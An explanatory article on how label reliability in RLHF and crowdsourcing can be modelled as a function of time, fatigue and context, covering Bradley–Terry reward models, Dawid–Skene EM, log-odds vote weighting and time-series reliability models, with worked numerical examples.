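# Weighting human feedback by when and in what state it was given

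## Labels, reward models and what reliability means

Many AI systems learn from human judgement. People mark scans as showing a tumour or not, sort comments into abusive and harmless, or choose the better of two chatbot answers, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs fit their judgements. These people are called labellers, though research papers also call them annotators, raters or crowd workers. Labellers make mistakes, so developers have to decide how much weight to give each label. They usually weight all labels equally, or give some people's labels more weight than others'. The weight could also depend on when a person gave the label and what condition they were in.

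Someone who compares chatbot answers for a living might read two replies to a question about a tenancy agreement at 9 a.m., check the disputed clause and pick the second reply. Eight hours and a few hundred comparisons later, she might skim a similar pair and pick the longer reply. The database records both choices in the same format, and the standard training method counts them equally.

### From a comparison to a training signal

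That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect preference comparisons, which are judgements of which of two answers is better, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores each answer with a single number. Then they train the language model to produce answers that score well.

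The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Nobody knows the scores in advance, so training infers them from the choices. Each comparison has a loss, −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one and large when it scores them the other way round. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over the dataset.

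The average is a plain mean, so the nine o'clock comparison gets the same weight as the five o'clock one. How much a comparison moves the scores depends only on the current gap, which determines the slope of the loss. The slope is 0.88 when a choice contradicts the reward model by two points and 0.12 when it agrees by two points. A careless choice that contradicts the rest of the data therefore affects the next adjustment more than a careful choice that agrees with the rest.

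Most developers also discard the strength of the preference. Lambert describes the common practice as reducing ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 used the size of the preference as a margin in the loss, but its developers dropped the margin for Llama 3 after they saw diminishing improvements. Without the strength, a near-indifferent choice at the end of a shift is recorded the same way as a confident one at the start.

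Unequal weights do occur in RLHF, though for other reasons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's InstructGPT on the work of about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 closely related comparisons, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled these into the dataset as if they were independent. The team therefore averaged the loss within each prompt. This adjusts the weight of each comparison for the number of answers to the prompt, but not for who ranked them or when.

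In the last step, the policy (the chatbot being trained) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the model it started as, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want and a policy that pursues it too far gets worse. The policy trains on any distortion that the comparisons introduce into the scores. Lambert explains that RLHF is now one component of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Human comparisons are used mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, where no automatic check would catch a bad label.

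Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If every comparison had a right answer and labellers erred independently at the same rate, each would be right about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). But people also disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, and the agreement rate doesn't separate these differences from errors. Reliability therefore needs two definitions. Where a task has a right answer, reliability is the probability that a label is right. For preferences, it is how closely a person's choices follow their own considered judgement.

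### Dawid and Skene's model of labeller error

The older theory covers tasks with a right answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records, where recorded answers contain errors and the true answer is often unavailable. Their model gives each labeller a table of error rates, now usually called a confusion matrix, which contains the probability that the labeller records each possible category given the true one. With two categories, the table reduces to two numbers, sensitivity (how often the labeller marks a true positive as positive) and specificity (how often the labeller marks a true negative as negative). If these are equal, one number q describes the labeller. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyses this simplest case, which it calls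 the "one-coin model".

The learner has neither the true labels nor the labellers' error rates, though either would make the other easy to estimate. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates them in turn. It starts with a guess at every true label, often the majority vote, and computes each labeller's error rates from those guesses. It then uses the error rates to recompute the probability of each possible true label, giving more influence to labellers who seem accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In the two-category case, let μ_i be the current probability that item i is positive, and let y_ij be 1 if labeller j marked it positive and 0 otherwise. The new estimate of j's sensitivity is Σ μ_i y_ij / Σ μ_i, the share of the probably positive items that j marked positive. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", but *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise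 Co-occurrences* (2019) cautions that the quality of the solution EM reaches is hard to characterise in general.

*Supervised Learning from Multiple Experts* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2009) tested the method on 2,115 regions from mammograms with biopsy results, using five simulated radiologists. Two were good (sensitivities 0.90 and 0.80) and three were novices not much better than chance (0.55 to 0.60). Majority voting gives the wrong label whenever the three novices make the same mistake. Measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the estimates of the true labels scored 0.962 with majority voting and 0.991 with EM. The simulated radiologists had constant error rates, so the test was very unlikely to count against a model that assumes them. On breast MRI scans labelled by four real radiologists, the gain in the estimated labels was much smaller, from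 0.937 with majority voting to 0.944 with EM.

The model is still in everyday use, and its labellers don't have to be human. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to combine the outputs of two language-model classifiers, starting from human gold labels. *BayesPath* (2026) estimates the confusions of an AI system that reads tissue slides, and identifies the main ones, such as mistaking heart for muscle, without any true labels.

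All of this rests on what may be called the fixed-reliability assumption, which is that each labeller's error rates are the same for every label they give, whatever the hour. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes the model as one in which "annotators have constant behavior". Researchers have already relaxed part of the assumption. Raykar and colleagues conceded in a footnote that some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise*, called constant reliability across items "a flawed assumption in many cases" and let reliability vary with the item, as when a scan is blurry. In their model, a labeller still reads the same blurry scan equally well at nine in the morning and at midnight.

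Preference learning adopted its own form of this assumption. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted a reward model to people's choices between one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They noticed that people sometimes choose wrongly even when one clip is far better, which is almost impossible under the plain Bradley–Terry formula. So they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. They justified this by saying raters have "a constant probability of making an error". Their contractors answered a query every three to five seconds, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, but the assumed 10% stayed the same throughout.

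### How much a vote should count

Once a learner has reliabilities, there is an exact answer to how it should use them. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, equally probable before any labels arrive. Labeller j is right with probability q_j, whichever answer is true, and errs independently of the others. If A is true, j chooses A with probability q_j; if B is true, j chooses A with probability 1 − q_j. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by q_j/(1 − q_j), and a vote for B divides them by the same factor. Independence allows the learner to multiply the factors from all the labellers together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

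ln(odds of A) = Σ w_j over those who chose A − Σ w_j over those who chose B, with w_j = ln(q_j/(1 − q_j)).

The learner picks A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative. If one answer is more common to begin with, the learner first adds A's prior log-odds to the sum. This rule always picks the more probable answer given the votes, so no other rule is right more often. The result comes from the study of committees. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) considered people with a common goal and unequal abilities, such as three department heads who run a firm. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* notes that several studies have proved the log-odds rule optimal under suitable assumptions. Raykar and colleagues found the same weights in their EM algorithm.

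Suppose two labels of reliability 0.65 favour A and one of reliability 0.90 favours B. The weights are

- ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 for each of the two votes for A, 1.24 together
- ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the vote for B.

B leads by 0.96, so it is the better answer with probability σ(0.96) ≈ 0.72, even though the majority chose A. It would take four labellers of reliability 0.65, all in agreement, to outvote the one at 0.90. A labeller at 0.50 has weight zero, and one who is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other answer. Weights rise steeply as reliability approaches 1. A labeller at 0.99 has a weight of 4.60, more than twice that of one at 0.90, so overestimating a good labeller's reliability can give them far too much weight.

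Reweighting means giving some labels more influence than others. The learner can use the weights to settle on one answer per item, as here, or carry the 0.72 into training as a soft label, so that the system learns "probably B". Either way, the weights are only as good as the reliabilities behind them. If every labeller had a reliability of 0.90 in the morning and 0.65 in the evening, and gave equal numbers of labels at each time, a model with one fixed rate per labeller would estimate about 0.78 for all three and return A.

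The independence condition matters as much. If the two labellers who chose A always err together, because they learned the same wrong rule or worked the same exhausting shift, their votes count as a single vote with a reliability of 0.62, and the probability of B rises to 0.83.

### What the record holds, and two kinds of error

A learner needs something to condition on to do better than fixed rates. Context is the recorded circumstances of a label, such as the hour, the time since the last break or the number of items already done. Labeller state is the person's condition at that moment, such as tiredness, distress or inattention, and nobody observes it directly. The learner has to infer state from context, and it can be wrong because 11 p.m. is late for someone who got up at seven but early for someone who works nights. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference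 Data*, point out that preference datasets often include timestamps but identify the rater less dependably, and usually lack context such as time on task, breaks, workload and the material a rater saw earlier.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no measurements. Their argument depends on a distinction between random errors and state bias, which holds whatever the measurements show. Random errors have no common direction, so they average out over many labels. State bias remains however many labels are averaged, because a change in state makes people favour a certain kind of answer, which pushes their judgements one way.

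Suppose rested labellers prefer a thorough answer to a short one 60% of the time, and 30% of all labels come from tired labellers. If tired labellers choose at random, the thorough answer is chosen in 57% of all comparisons. The gap between the two answers' scores in the reward model shrinks from 0.41 to 0.28, but their order is still right. If tired labellers instead choose the short answer 80% of the time because it is quicker to read, the thorough answer is chosen in only 48% of comparisons, and the order reverses. In both cases, collecting more labels increases statistical confidence in the resulting order, even when it is wrong. The reversal can happen even if tired labellers err independently of one another. If a whole shift tires together, the labels also carry less independent information than their number suggests.

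There are three views on what to do about it. One is that a learner should estimate how reliability varies with context and give less weight to labels from circumstances in which people make more mistakes. Another is that strain can change what a person prefers as well as how often she makes mistakes, and that reweighting a changed judgement cannot recover the one she would have made when rested. The third is that labels should be collected differently, with shorter sessions, breaks and second looks at doubtful items, so that less needs correcting afterwards.

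## The case for modelling reliability as a function of context

Giving less weight to labels from error-prone hours is easiest to defend on tasks that have a right answer, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. If a labeller makes more mistakes late in her shift, the time of a label is evidence about whether it is right.

A model that assumes fixed reliability loses information, and the loss can be measured in bits. Suppose a labeller is right 90% of the time at the start of a shift and 73% of the time after six hours, and gives half her labels at each point. A fixed-reliability model assigns her a single rate of 82%. When two answers are equally probable beforehand, a label of reliability q supplies 1 − H(q) bits of information about the right one, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). A perfect label therefore supplies one bit and a coin flip supplies none. Her fresh labels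 supply 0.53 bits each and her tired ones 0.16. A learner that uses the separate rates gets 0.35 bits per label on average, while one that uses only the 82% rate gets 0.31. Recording the time therefore yields about a tenth more information from labels the developer has already paid for.

If the learner knows the reliabilities exactly, the extra information is never negative, because 1 − H(q) is convex. Its average over two reliabilities is at least as large as its value at their average. The gain is zero only if reliability doesn't vary. In practice the learner has to estimate the reliabilities, and bad estimates can reduce the information by more than a tenth.

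A learner should weight late labels rather than delete them, because deletion in this example would discard nearly a quarter of the information. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, applied this principle to a different problem. They asked 11 people who couldn't program to help pick the correct database query for each of 240 questions. Participants saw the outputs of several candidate queries and chose the output they thought was right. When a candidate query conflicted with a person's choice, the system lowered its probability instead of eliminating it, using Bayes' theorem and a learned model of how people answer. The resulting queries were correct 75% of the time, the same as the original annotations by database experts, compared with 59% for the language model's first choices. The system didn't adjust for time or fatigue.

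### A reliability model with context in it

A simple model that includes context is

logit q_ij = a_j + b·h_ij + c·n_ij − d_i, where logit q = ln(q/(1 − q)).

The terms are:

- q_ij, the probability that labeller j's label on item i is right
- a_j, labeller j's log-odds of being right at the start of a daytime shift, on an item of average difficulty
- h_ij, the hours j had worked when she labelled item i, and b, the change in log-odds for each hour
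- n_ij, which is 1 if she gave the label at night and 0 otherwise, and c, the change in log-odds at night
- d_i, the difficulty of item i, which is positive for harder items and averages zero over all items.

The average difficulty has to be fixed because adding the same constant to every a_j and every d_i leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The model assumes that a labeller is equally reliable whichever answer is true. If she misses tumours more often than she reports ones that aren't there, the learner can fit one such equation for sensitivity and another for specificity.

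The logit keeps q between 0 and 1 whatever values the terms take, and it makes each effect multiply the odds of a right answer. With b = −0.2, every hour of work multiplies the odds by e^(−0.2), or 0.82. With c = −0.5, working at night multiplies them by 0.61. The optimal voting rule also weights each label by this logit, so once the learner has fitted the model, it can add up the terms for a label and use the total as that label's weight.

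In one example, a labeller with a = 2.2 and b = −0.2 works by day on items of average difficulty, so the other terms are zero.

| Hours worked | Vote weight | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

Over six hours the labeller's reliability falls by less than a fifth, but her vote weight falls by more than half, from 2.2 to 1.0. If she labels an item while fresh and two equally able colleagues both give the opposite label after six hours of work, her label wins by 2.2 to 2.0 and is right with probability 0.55. With equal weights, the colleagues' label would win.

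Item difficulty can change the result, because the learner subtracts d_i from every vote, which changes the total more for the side with more votes. On a harder item with d = 0.5, the fresh label wins by 1.7 to 1.0. On an easier one with d = −0.5, the tired pair wins by 3.0 to 2.7. This makes sense, since tired people still get easy items right, and two who agree are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

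The same slope also lowers reliability by different amounts for different people. An expert with a = 4 loses 1.2 in weight over six hours, the same as everyone else, but her reliability only falls from 0.98 to 0.94.

Two of the model's assumptions may not hold. The first is that the logit changes linearly with hours worked. People may improve for the first half hour as they get used to the task, and the learner would need a curved function of hours to represent this. The second is that the logit can go below zero. After six hours, the labeller in the table would have a weight of −0.5 on an item with d = 1.5, so the learner would count her vote as one for the opposite answer. That is right for a trick question, which misleads most people who see it, but wrong if people who are too tired to work out the answer simply guess. Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Instance-Level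 Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, avoided this by assuming that a labeller either gives the right label or picks one at random from all the categories. With two categories, even a labeller who always picks at random is right half the time, so no vote has a negative weight.

### Estimating the function without known answers

If the correct answers were known, the learner could estimate a, b, c and d by ordinary logistic regression. Otherwise, it can use Dawid and Skene's expectation–maximisation procedure, replacing the table of error rates with a regression.

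1. *Guess the true labels.* For each item, set μ_i, the probability that the true label is positive, to the share of labellers who marked it positive.
2. *Fit the reliability function.* Compute r_ij, the current probability that each label is right, which is μ_i if the labeller marked the item positive and 1 − μ_i if not. Then choose a, b, c and d to maximise Σ [r_ij ln q_ij + (1 − r_ij) ln(1 − q_ij)]. This is logistic regression in which each label counts partly as a success and partly as a failure.
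3. *Update the true labels.* For each item, add the fitted logits of the labellers who marked it positive and subtract those of the labellers who marked it negative. Add the prior log-odds if positives are rarer or more common than negatives. The total is the new log-odds that the item is positive, and σ of the total is the new μ_i.
4. *Repeat* the fitting and updating steps until the estimates stop changing.

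Suppose one fresh labeller marked an item positive and two tired ones marked it negative. The loop starts with μ = 0.33, so the first regression counts the fresh label as one third right. If the regression over all items gives weights of 2.2 for a fresh label and 1.0 for each tired one, the update raises μ to 0.55. The next regression therefore counts the fresh label as 55% right, which slightly strengthens the evidence that fresh labels are reliable.

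The loop can detect fatigue without any answers to check against by comparing how often people agree. With the numbers in the table and independent errors, two fresh labellers agree on 82% of items, a fresh and a six-hour labeller on 68%, and two six-hour labellers on 61%. A single reliability for everyone would make these rates equal, but one that falls with hours worked can produce all three. The learner needs items that people labelled at different points in their shifts. If everyone saw the same items in the same order, a late fall in agreement could also mean that the late items were harder, and the learner would need gold items to tell the difference.

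Measuring workers by their agreement with the group also gives no protection against collusion or a bias that the whole crowd shares, as Jung and Lease (2015) pointed out in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*. If tired labellers all tend to make the same mistake, they will agree closely with one another and the loop will raise their weights.

The starting guess matters too, because EM can settle on a poor solution. Li and colleagues ran a similar loop with two neural networks, one predicting the true label from the text and the other predicting whether a given labeller would get that text right. Before starting the loop, they trained both networks on labels from a simpler method, either majority voting or Dawid and Skene's model, and counted a labeller as reliable on an item if her label matched that method's answer. They found that better starting labels led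 to better final results. Their reliability network took the text and the labeller's identity as inputs. Context, such as the hour or the time since a break, could be added as further inputs.

### Pooling evidence across labellers

Most labellers give too few labels for a learner to estimate a separate fatigue effect for each of them. Suppose someone gives 40 labels spread evenly over an eight-hour shift. Even if the learner knows which labels were right, the standard error of the labeller's slope b is roughly 1/√(n · q(1 − q) · Var(h)), where n is the number of labels, q(1 − q) averages about 0.16 for the labeller in the table, and the variance of hours worked is 5.3. This gives 0.17. A true slope of −0.2 would be hard to distinguish from no effect, and the learner could even conclude that the labeller improves as the day goes on. If 50 such labellers share one slope, the learner can estimate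 it from 2,000 labels, and the standard error falls to 0.02.

A shared slope implies that everyone tires at the same rate. Partial pooling gives each labeller her own slope, but treats the slopes as clustered around a team average and estimates how widely they spread. The learner then pulls each person's estimate towards the average, and pulls harder when she has given fewer labels. Say the team's slope is −0.2, the spread between people has a standard deviation of 0.1, and one labeller's own data suggest −0.6. After 40 labels, the learner should move only a quarter of the way towards her own figure, to −0.30. After 400 labels with the same result, it should move about three quarters of the way, to −0.51.

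Pooling steadies the ability term a_j in the same way. A new labeller who gets her first three items right has an observed reliability of 1, which would give her vote infinite weight. Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, dealt with this by giving every labeller imaginary earlier results, known as pseudo-counts. They needed this because many of their volunteers had classified only a few images. If the learner starts everyone with eight right and two wrong, the new labeller's estimated reliability is 11/13, or 0.85, and her weight is 1.7. After a few hundred real labels, the imaginary ones have little effect.

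Item difficulty needs pooling most, since an item may have only three labels. The learner can pull each d_i towards zero, or predict it from features of the item, such as how blurry a scan is. Li and colleagues pooled by using one network with the same parameters for all labellers. Each labeller's identity was only one of the network's inputs, so anything it learned from one person's mistakes could affect its predictions for the rest.

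### Where the model comes from

The logistic form comes from research on items, with no reference to time. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, published the first version of their item-dependent model. In the longer version of 2013, Yan and colleagues wrote labeller t's reliability on an item with features x as

η_t(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−w_t·x − γ_t)).

The vector w_t measures how much each feature helps or hinders this labeller, and γ_t is her general level, which plays the same role as a_j. A second logistic function predicts the true label from the same features. Training sets the parameters of both functions to make the observed labels as probable as possible, summing over the unknown true labels, so it produces a classifier as well as an estimate of each labeller's strengths. Yan and colleagues reported clear advantages over methods that give each labeller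 one fixed reliability, and evidence that expertise varies between items in real tasks.

Adding h and n to the features x in their reliability function turns it into the context model, but context should stay out of the classifier. Whether a scan shows a tumour doesn't depend on when someone looked at it, and a classifier given the hour could learn that scans read at night tend to be healthy, when the night readers are missing tumours. Yan and colleagues also gave each labeller a separate vector w_t without pooling, which would be a poor choice for fatigue effects because most people supply few labels.

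#### Tracking accuracy as it drifts

In the same year, Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, let reliability change over time without saying what caused the change. Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, give the equation behind the method as

x_t = x_(t−1) + ε_t,

where x_t is the labeller's hidden level of performance at step t and ε_t is random noise. This is a random walk. The level at each step equals the previous level plus a small change that is as likely to be up as down.

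Donmez and colleagues tracked this hidden level with a particle filter. The filter keeps a large set of guesses, called particles, about the labeller's current accuracy. At each step it shifts every particle slightly at random, to allow for drift, then reweights the particles by how well each predicted the latest label. With only two particles, at 0.9 and 0.6, weighted equally, the estimated accuracy is 0.75. If the labeller gets the next item right, Bayes' theorem changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the estimate rises to 0.78. If she gets it wrong, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and the estimate drops to 0.66. An error moves the estimate three times as far as a right answer because errors are rarer under both guesses. When the true answer is uncertain, the filter can average over the possible answers.

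The method used these estimates to choose whom to ask next. In the reported results, it produced better labels than a majority vote of everyone and tracked accuracy well without gold labels. Jung and Lease later listed it among methods that assume a gold answer for every label, but its abstract contradicts this. Jung, Park and Lease observed that the evidence for it came entirely from simulation. That evidence shows that the filter can follow drift of the assumed kind, but not that people drift that way.

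Simpson and colleagues applied a similar idea to real volunteers. Galaxy Zoo Supernovae is an online project in which members of the public look at telescope images and judge whether a bright spot is a possible supernova. Each volunteer had a confusion matrix, as in Dawid and Skene's model, but this table could change after every image. The logit of each probability in it was a weight w that followed a random walk,

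w_τ = w_(τ−1) + v_τ,

where τ counts the images that the volunteer had classified and v_τ is the drift.

If the learner allows too little drift, its estimates lag behind real changes, and if it allows too much, they overreact to every slip. Simpson and colleagues used the responses to estimate how much drift to allow. The variance of a yes-or-no response with probability π is π(1 − π), which is greatest when π is one half. If an unexpected response lowers the estimated probability of a volunteer's usual response from 0.9 to 0.8, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.16. The model sets the drift variance for the next step to the difference, 0.07, which lets the estimates change more. After an expected response the variance falls, and the model sets the drift variance to zero.

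Their method also makes two passes through the data: a forward pass estimates each volunteer's reliability from earlier responses, and a backward pass revises that estimate using later ones. A mistake at 3 p.m., for example, is weaker evidence of unreliability if the next 20 labels are right than if half of them are wrong. The backward pass is useful for training data, which developers usually analyse after everyone has finished. A system that has to decide in real time whether to trust a tiring expert can use only the forward pass.

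When Simpson and colleagues compared methods on the supernova data, the version with fixed reliabilities far outperformed other established ways of combining the volunteers' judgements. They used the dynamic version mainly to study how individuals changed. The data limited what that version could show, because the volunteers gave 48,791 responses to images without a supernova and only 5,134 to images with one. Simpson and colleagues warned that with so few supernova images, easy or instructive ones could distort the tables they inferred. They were thinking mostly of volunteers learning the task, but a random walk can track fatigue just as easily.

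#### Learning how each person changes

Jung, Park and Lease objected that Donmez and colleagues had fixed the dynamics in advance and made them the same for everyone. In the records of real crowd workers, they found one person whose errors became more frequent over time and another whose errors became rarer. They proposed

x_t = c + φx_(t−1) + ε_t, with P(label t is right) = σ(x_t),

and estimated c and φ separately for each worker. (This c is a constant push on performance and has nothing to do with the night effect above.) The random walk is the special case c = 0 and φ = 1.

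The parameter φ measures how strongly performance on one label carries over to the next. When φ is near 1, right and wrong answers come in long runs; when it is near 0, the last label doesn't help predict the next one; and when it is near −1, the worker alternates between right and wrong answers. If φ is between −1 and 1, performance settles around a long-run level of c/(1 − φ). For example, c = 0.1 and φ = 0.9 give a long-run level of 1.0 and a reliability of 0.73. A worker who starts at −1 gradually improves towards that level, moving to −0.8 and then −0.62, while one who starts at 2.2 declines towards it, moving to 2.08 and then 1.97, as a tiring worker might.

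A random walk has no level to return to, so it doesn't predict recovery after a bad spell. Suppose a worker whose usual level is 2.2 drops to 1.0. Under a random walk, the best prediction of her level at every future label is 1.0. If the learned values are c = 0.22 and φ = 0.9, the model predicts that she will recover half the drop within seven labels. The random walk's uncertainty also grows without limit for predictions further ahead, while the uncertainty of the model with φ = 0.9 levels off.

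Jung and colleagues tested their time-series model on a public dataset from 2011, in which crowd workers judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries and experts had supplied the right answers. They used 63 workers with an average of 163 labels each, although their results refer to 73 workers. For each worker, the model learned from the first ten labels and then predicted, one label at a time, whether the next would be right. The baseline was the share of the worker's labels that had been right so far. The model predicted better than the baseline for all but seven workers, as measured by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes.

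They also let the model abstain when its predicted probability fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Labels generated with the time-series model then matched the experts 79% of the time, compared with 71% for running accuracy and 59% for the workers' original labels. The comparison with the original labels favours the model, because it could skip cases that the workers had to answer. The running-accuracy baseline could abstain too, so the eight-point gap between the two methods is better evidence that the order of a person's errors contains useful information. Both methods also had a full record of each worker's right and wrong answers, which a developer would rarely have.

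Jung and Lease therefore looked at what happens with only a few gold labels per worker, using 49 workers from the same dataset. With fewer than about 25 gold labels, spreading them over time tended to give better predictions than using them all at the start, as one would expect if people change. Between gold labels, one version of their method gradually reduced the influence of what it had inferred from the last one, dividing it by two at the second unchecked label, by three at the third, and so on.

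#### Attention as a curve

Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, returned to a specified pattern. They wrote that existing methods all treated label quality as stable, though Donmez, Simpson and Jung had each already dropped that assumption. In their model, a worker's attention rises during a warm-up period and then falls. They used the number of tasks completed as a stand-in for time and described attention with a Poisson curve,

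attention at task i ∝ e^(−m) m^i / i!, with m = N_w/λ_w,

where N_w is the number of tasks given to worker w and λ_w is estimated for each worker. The probability of a right label is proportional to attention. They treat λ_w as the number of tasks a worker can do before attention fades, so that a developer could stop assigning work at that point, although the formula puts the peak near N_w/λ_w tasks.

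The Poisson shape is a strong assumption. A Poisson curve that peaks at task 50 falls to about a seventh of its peak by task 64. If reliability fell in proportion, a worker who was right 90% of the time at her best would soon be right far less often than someone guessing. Tu and colleagues also tried a Gaussian curve, which declines more gradually.

Their tests used labelled photographs of dogs and birds, questions from a television quiz and news articles. To test the attention model, they estimated each worker's average reliability, generated new labels in which reliability followed the assumed curve, and compared their method with a version that ignored attention. With the Poisson curve, modelling attention raised accuracy from 0.851 to 0.876 on the bird photographs and from 0.910 to 0.932 on the quiz questions. Across all four datasets and both curves, the gain was between 0.6 and 2.6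 percentage points. Because Tu and colleagues built the pattern into the labels, the result is evidence that the method can exploit a known curve, but not that real workers follow one. Even with a pronounced pattern and a model of the right shape, the gain was at most a few points, because each item had labels from several people and the others could often correct a tired worker's mistakes.

### Recorded context or a tracked state

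The logistic model predicts reliability from recorded covariates, such as hours worked, and Tu's attention curve predicts it from the number of tasks. The models of Donmez, Simpson and Jung instead infer a hidden state from the person's recent labels and assume nothing about what makes it change.

Covariates work even before there is any evidence from the day itself. Once the learner has estimated b from other people and other days, it can lower the weight of a new labeller's sixth-hour labels as soon as they arrive. It can also compare schedules nobody has tried, such as a shift that ends two hours earlier. The estimates are also easy to inspect, because a developer who sees b = −0.2 can tell what effect the learner has estimated and check it.

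A learner that tracks reliability as a changing state can detect a drop only after the labeller starts making more mistakes. Suppose a labeller's reliability suddenly drops from 0.90 to 0.73, and the learner starts with even odds that it has changed. Even if the learner can check every label, it needs about 26 labels on average before the odds of a change reach 20 to 1. If it relies only on gold items, whose answers are known, and these make up one label in 20, it needs more than 500 labels, by which time her shift may be over. Comparing her with other labellers on the same items shortens the wait, but each comparison is weaker evidence than a known answer.

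Covariates can't account for a cause that isn't in the record. A labeller who comes to work after a night up with a sick child starts an ordinary daytime shift with zero hours worked, so the logistic model gives her first label full weight. A model that tracks her reliability over time will eventually reflect her errors. It can also follow changes that nobody thought to include as covariates, like growing skill or a confusing update to the instructions.

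Extrapolation is also risky. The line in the table fits shifts of up to eight hours. Extended to 16 hours, it gives a weight of −1.0 and a reliability of 0.27, as if exhausted people usually chose the wrong answer. A learner can reasonably apply a fitted slope to new people and dates, but it shouldn't apply it to shifts much longer than those in its data.

The two strategies can be combined by adding a hidden state to the logistic model:

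logit q = a_j + b·h + c·n − d_i + x_t, with x_t = φx_(t−1) + ε_t.

The covariates account for the variation that people share, and x_t captures whatever is unusual about this person today. With φ below 1, x_t fades towards zero when there is no new evidence. Simpson's model would need only a small change to work this way, because it already multiplies its drifting weights by a vector of inputs, which currently contains only the true class of the image.

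The combined model would also need a different unit of time. Simpson, Jung and Tu all measured time in labels, so in their models an hour's lunch between two labels has the same effect as a two-second pause. If each step of x_t represents a minute instead, a bad spell before lunch counts for less after it, and the hours worked and the night term can come from the same timestamps.

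## Context-dependent reliability in preference comparisons

Preference comparisons often have no right answer, but a learner can still estimate how closely choices follow the scores. Adding context to the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(A beats B | context c) = σ(β(c) · (r_A − r_B)).

The scores r_A and r_B stay the same in every context, and only the choice precision β(c) changes with circumstances such as the hour or the time since a break. At β = 1 the formula reduces to the standard one, and at β = 0 labellers are equally likely to pick either answer. At very high β, they pick the higher-scored answer almost every time, even when the gap in scores is small. With a gap of 2, a labeller picks the higher-scored answer 88% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 0.5 and 62% at β = 0.25.

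Lowering β has the same effect on choices as moving the two answers closer together. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses the temperature T = 1/β, gives the example of a simulated labeller who judges a pair correctly 90% of the time at T = 1 and 75% of the time at T = 2. A large enough gap makes up for low precision, so a labeller at β = 0.25 chooses between answers 8 points apart as reliably as a rested labeller at β = 1 chooses between answers 2 points apart.

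*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two ways that less committed labellers may behave. They may judge every comparison less precisely (a lower β), or they may guess at random on some comparisons and judge the rest with full care. When two answers are 2 points apart, a labeller at β = 0.25 and one who guesses on 68% of comparisons both pick the better answer 62% of the time. When the answers are 8 points apart, the labeller at β = 0.25 picks the better one 88% of the time, but the one who guesses does so only 66% of the time. Pairs with an obvious winner can therefore show which model fits. The 10% error rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed comes from the random-guessing model.

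A simple way to make the precision β depend on hours worked, h, is to set ln β = −g·h, which keeps β positive and equal to 1 at the start of a shift. With g = 0.173, β halves every four hours and reaches 0.25 after eight. The formula can also include a term for night work and a pooled term for each labeller, as in the model for tasks with a right answer.

### Why β has to be 1 in one context

Choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the score gap. Doubling every score and halving every β leaves them unchanged, so the two versions cannot be distinguished from choice data, however much is collected. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each person their own β. Because of this ambiguity, its first fit recovers only each person's parameters multiplied by their β, and it has to estimate β in a separate step. Papers with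 a single β usually set it to 1, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) does "for simplicity".

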